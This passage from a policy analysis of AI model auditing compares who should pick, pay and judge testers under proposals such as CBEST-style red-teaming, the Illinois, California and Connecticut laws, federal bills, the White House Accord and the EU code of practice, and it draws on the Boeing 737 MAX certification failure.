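They also scored the rarity of the skills involved, public attention and market concentration. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares. They assumed AI has six main firms, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. They counted anything above 1,000 as high. A concentrated market makes public testing more practical, since an agency can examine the products of six firms much more easily than those of six thousand.

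Each factor scored one, two or three, and the average gave a rough overall score. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43, and the government is heavily involved at every stage in both. Accounting and radio devices scored lowest at 1.43, and private parties do most of the work in those sectors.

AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be. The bottom of that range is close to the score for credit ratings, and the top is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison can therefore suggest who should do the testing only once somebody has separately judged how critical AI is.

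Some of the proxies are also questionable. For example, longer technical standards count as a sign of greater uncertainty, but they could just as easily mean that engineers understand a danger well.

### The three-step rule

Stein and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule for deciding who should carry out a particular test:

1. Decide how critical the test is. If it is critical, a public body or a tester appointed by one should do it. A company should choose its own tester only where people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
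2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of tests that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of tester whose strengths match the answers to the first two steps.

One proposal would have public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, and that require both grey-box or white-box access and sensitive information. A testing team might combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the laboratory. Private auditors would check companies' governance and most of their security, and run simpler black-box tests such as benchmarks. The government would accredit these auditors, set quality standards and penalise poor work.

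The division could change over time. In several industries, private auditors took over some of the work after public bodies had learned from years of access to companies' information and written more standardized guidelines. A government institute might start by testing for a new danger itself and later hand the routine tests to private firms.

### How many people would the government need?

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by counting the people who do audit work at US agencies, dividing that number by each industry's revenue, and scaling the result to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Aviation had about 1,800 such staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars. At that ratio, AI would have about 720, though they gave their estimate as a range.

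| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to US AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

From this they conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proves highly critical. They call the figures rough and concede that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue grew tenfold, the aviation comparison would imply 6,000 to 9,000 people, even if the laboratories released no more models than before. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain because it comes from multiplying 40 people by a very large factor.

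Their second estimate started from the staff time each kind of test would take. Eleven people from laboratories, regulators, universities and nonprofits estimated this for one to three years ahead, assuming the risks were high. They estimated that expert red teaming of a single model would need 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave the same range for deeper tests of a model's abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects on society. An automated benchmark would need only one to three people for a week.

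Running those four demanding kinds of test on 20 major models a year would occupy between 67 and 667 people full-time. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which is near the bottom of that range, and CAISI probably has fewer than 67. But public bodies wouldn't have to do all four alone.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry. They didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works, so their method couldn't reveal a well-matched regime that fails. They accept that history and politics also shape who does the auditing, and nine cases are too few to separate those effects from the effect of criticality.

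Aviation ranks second of the nine for government involvement, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA can't check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays the salaries of the employees who do this work on its aircraft.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it did so before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about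 this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had long delegated some safety certification to manufacturers, and commercial flying had become very safe under this arrangement. But with the 737 MAX, the FAA relied on Boeing to explain a system that FAA engineers didn't fully understand, while Boeing was rushing to match a rival aircraft. A government that accepted a laboratory's own tests of a new kind of model would be in a similar position. It would need people able to repeat some of the tests in order to notice what the laboratory left out.

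More public staff might not have been enough, though, because the committee also found that FAA managers had in some cases overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more say over which company employees act on its behalf and by banning companies from interfering with those employees' work.

### How private firms attack British banks

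CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, is the closest established model for red-teaming AI with private firms. It tests whether banks and other important financial institutions could withstand a realistic cyberattack. A test has four stages:

1. The regulator asks an institution to take part, and they agree which important services the test will cover.
2. An accredited private firm studies who would be likely to attack that institution and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
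3. An accredited team of penetration testers uses the scenarios to attack the institution's live systems. Only a small group inside the institution knows about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice.
4. The institution draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors check that it follows the plan.

The bank chooses and pays the firms, which could tempt them to test it less rigorously. But the regulator follows the test from the start and sees the results, so the bank and its testers would struggle to hide a serious finding. A firm also needs its accreditation for future work. The test has no pass mark, which gives a bank less reason to want a weak test.

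CBEST shows that private firms can do very sensitive adversarial work while a public authority decides who gets tested and follows up on the findings. It doesn't show how much safer the banks become. The individual reports are confidential, and the public summaries keep describing basic weaknesses such as poor password protection and unpatched software.

Two of the conditions that make CBEST work are missing in AI. British banks need a licence to operate, so they can't easily ignore a supervisor, whereas AISI relies on the laboratories' agreement. Britain also has many firms that know how to break into a bank's computer systems, but few that can test whether a model is scheming.

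### What the new American laws require

Most American laws and bills on outside testing rely on independent verification organizations, or on auditors who do similar work. Fathom campaigns for this approach. In its statement on Connecticut's law, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes a division of labour in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts check whether companies meet them, and companies volunteer for verification because it benefits them.

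Illinois has gone furthest, because its law makes independent audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

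The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate, but isn't required to red-team the model. A company largely sets its own danger thresholds, so it could get a clean audit for following a weak policy.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, contains some useful protections. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which has a business built on Claude.

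California's law sets up a system of verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers can qualify. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, provided the fees don't depend on the result. They can lose their status for conflicts of interest, poor standards or cybersecurity lapses. If someone later sues over harm from a model, a court can consider the audit, but the audit won't decide the case. The California Senate press release says the law will help ensure AI "remains safe and beneficial", which is optimistic because developers don't have to take part.

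Connecticut will try a stronger incentive. The legislature's research office, OLR (2026), explains that the state can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. If a verified model injures someone or damages property, the company can use the verification as evidence when the victim sues. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also can't use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

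Unlike in Hadfield's description, each would-be verifier in the pilot proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, and the state decides whether to approve the application. A verifier could attract more customers by proposing a lenient standard. The state can revoke its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods, but this would not prevent that harm.

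Other states have done less. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such verifiers would be useful, and Kalkar and colleagues list an Ohio bill that would create a voluntary licence.

### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Two proposals in Congress would go further than most of the state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, who would check that developers are reducing catastrophic risks, and CAISI would develop the standards.

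The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was still a discussion draft in October, when Kalkar and colleagues compared the proposals. It also calls for checks twice a year, but CAISI itself would license the verifiers. The verifiers would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and the act would override some state AI laws. Immunity might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

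Anthropic has proposed its own bill to lawmakers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act under the bill only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders. But testers rarely know that a catastrophe is imminent, and a jailbreak that works on every request might not qualify until someone was about to misuse it.

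The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would presumably apply, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

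### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for outside tests of models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators run these tests. A developer can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

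The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer also chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge the results.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which the code is meant to help them do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require fixes, have a model withdrawn, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, while the largest fine in Illinois for a repeat violation is $3 million.

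### Who picks, pays and judges

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who judges | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813; signed September 2026 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may | The verifier | No penalty for the developer; a poor verifier can lose its status |
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The auditor reports; the attorney general enforces | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for breaking the law |
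| Connecticut pilot; from October 2027 | The company, from up to five approved verifiers | OLR names no payer | The verifier, by measures the state has approved | The company can lose its verification and its use in court |
| FRONTIER AI Act; introduced July 2026 | Commerce licenses the pool | Not settled in Kalkar and colleagues' comparison | A licensed verifier | Not settled in the comparison |
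| Great American AI Act; discussion draft | CAISI licenses the pool | Not settled in the comparison | A licensed verifier | Not settled in the comparison |
| White House Accord; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The company | The company, which hires the auditor | The auditor, with standards still to come | No legal penalty, since the accord is voluntary |
| EU code; enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer first, then the AI Office | Required fixes, withdrawal or fines under the AI Act |

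When risks are critical, the three-step rule recommends that a government body choose who tests the model. None of the three American state laws provides for this. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office can bring in its own experts if it doubts a developer's results.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would take the choice of verifier away from companies. Companies would pay fees based on the size and complexity of the work, much as drug companies pay towards the US government's review of new medicines. Verifiers would compete for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee at the fund would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the company nor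 the first verifier could block.

They support this with the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The Gujarat pollution experiment also supports their argument. However, a fund would be slow to set up, and most of the bodies it depends on don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

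Stein and colleagues think the public body that supervises private testers should also test models, because it learns by testing and can then judge other people's work. Kalkar and colleagues disagree. They think a body that licenses verifiers must not run evaluations itself, since that would create a conflict of interest. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI, which already tests models, license verifiers.

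The 737 MAX case supports Stein and colleagues' view that regulators need skill, because a regulator that has stopped doing the work itself may not notice when others do it badly. A government could get most of both benefits by having one body test models and another license the private testers, and by letting the licensing body borrow experts from the testing body.

### A biological test

Suppose a laboratory has a new model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. Many outsiders could die, nobody knows exactly how much the model helps, and checking takes trials with human participants. An attacker could also learn from the results which steps the model makes easier. Under the first step of the rule, the test is clearly critical, so the laboratory shouldn't choose who runs it.

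The second step complicates this, because many of the best biologists and biosecurity testers work outside government. But only a few models a year need such a test, so speed and volume matter less than for a mass-market product. A publicly appointed team therefore seems best. AISI or CAISI would choose an organisation such as SecureBio, set the pass mark before the trial and judge the results. The laboratory would supply a version of the model without safeguards, and ideally pay into a fund rather than pay the testers directly.

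In practice, this would mainly change who hires the testers and who can see a bad result. Mostly the same people would do the experiments. The laboratory could still run its own automated biology questions first, since these are cheap and finding a serious problem early would save everyone time.

### A cyber test

Cybersecurity needs at least two kinds of test, and the rule treats them differently. One measures whether a model can break into well-defended systems without help. Because this test is critical and requires classified knowledge, a public body should run it. The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 partly provides for this. Perhaps federally funded research centres should check the public body's work.

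The other kind of test attacks the safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting such help. A successful jailbreak is sensitive too, which favours a public tester. But laboratories change their filters often, and each change can create a new vulnerability, so there is a lot of testing to do, and many private firms already have the skills. The rule therefore supports both public and private testers here, and something like CBEST would be a sensible compromise. Accredited firms would attack the safeguards all year, using intelligence from a government agency, and AISI or CAISI would see every result and repeat a sample of the attacks. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, whose safeguards private firms also tested, suggest that repeating a sample would be worthwhile.

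The three-step rule leaves out the risk that the test itself will harm outsiders. A government should accredit a firm for cyber tests only after checking that the firm can contain the model. AISI should meet the same standard.

### Ordinary consumer harms

Most harms from AI products are more familiar, such as a shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy or a tutoring program teaching a child the wrong method. People understand these problems fairly well, testers can check for them cheaply, and the results would help few attackers. There are also thousands of products, too many for any government institute to test. Under the rule, private auditors would test them, using standard tests under public supervision, much as with radio devices.

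These auditors should test the product in use as well as the model behind it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the second use may need an independent check. For a tutoring program, they would want a verifier who knows about both education and AI, chosen by a committee and paid by a fund. Schools and parents would get the findings they need, but not the developer's secrets. If a school used the program for a different purpose, the old findings wouldn't automatically apply.

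A rule based on the severity of single disasters can underestimate small, frequent harms. If people have 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, 1,000 go badly wrong every day. A regulator should therefore collect complaints across products and look for patterns that no single audit would reveal.

Some consumer harms also belong in the critical group. For example, it is uncertain whether months of talking to a companion chatbot leave a lonely teenager worse off, but the harm could be very serious, and a proper study would be expensive. The company has the usage records but little reason to publish an unwelcome answer. Under the three-step rule, a public body should run that study or choose who does, even though the product is an ordinary app.
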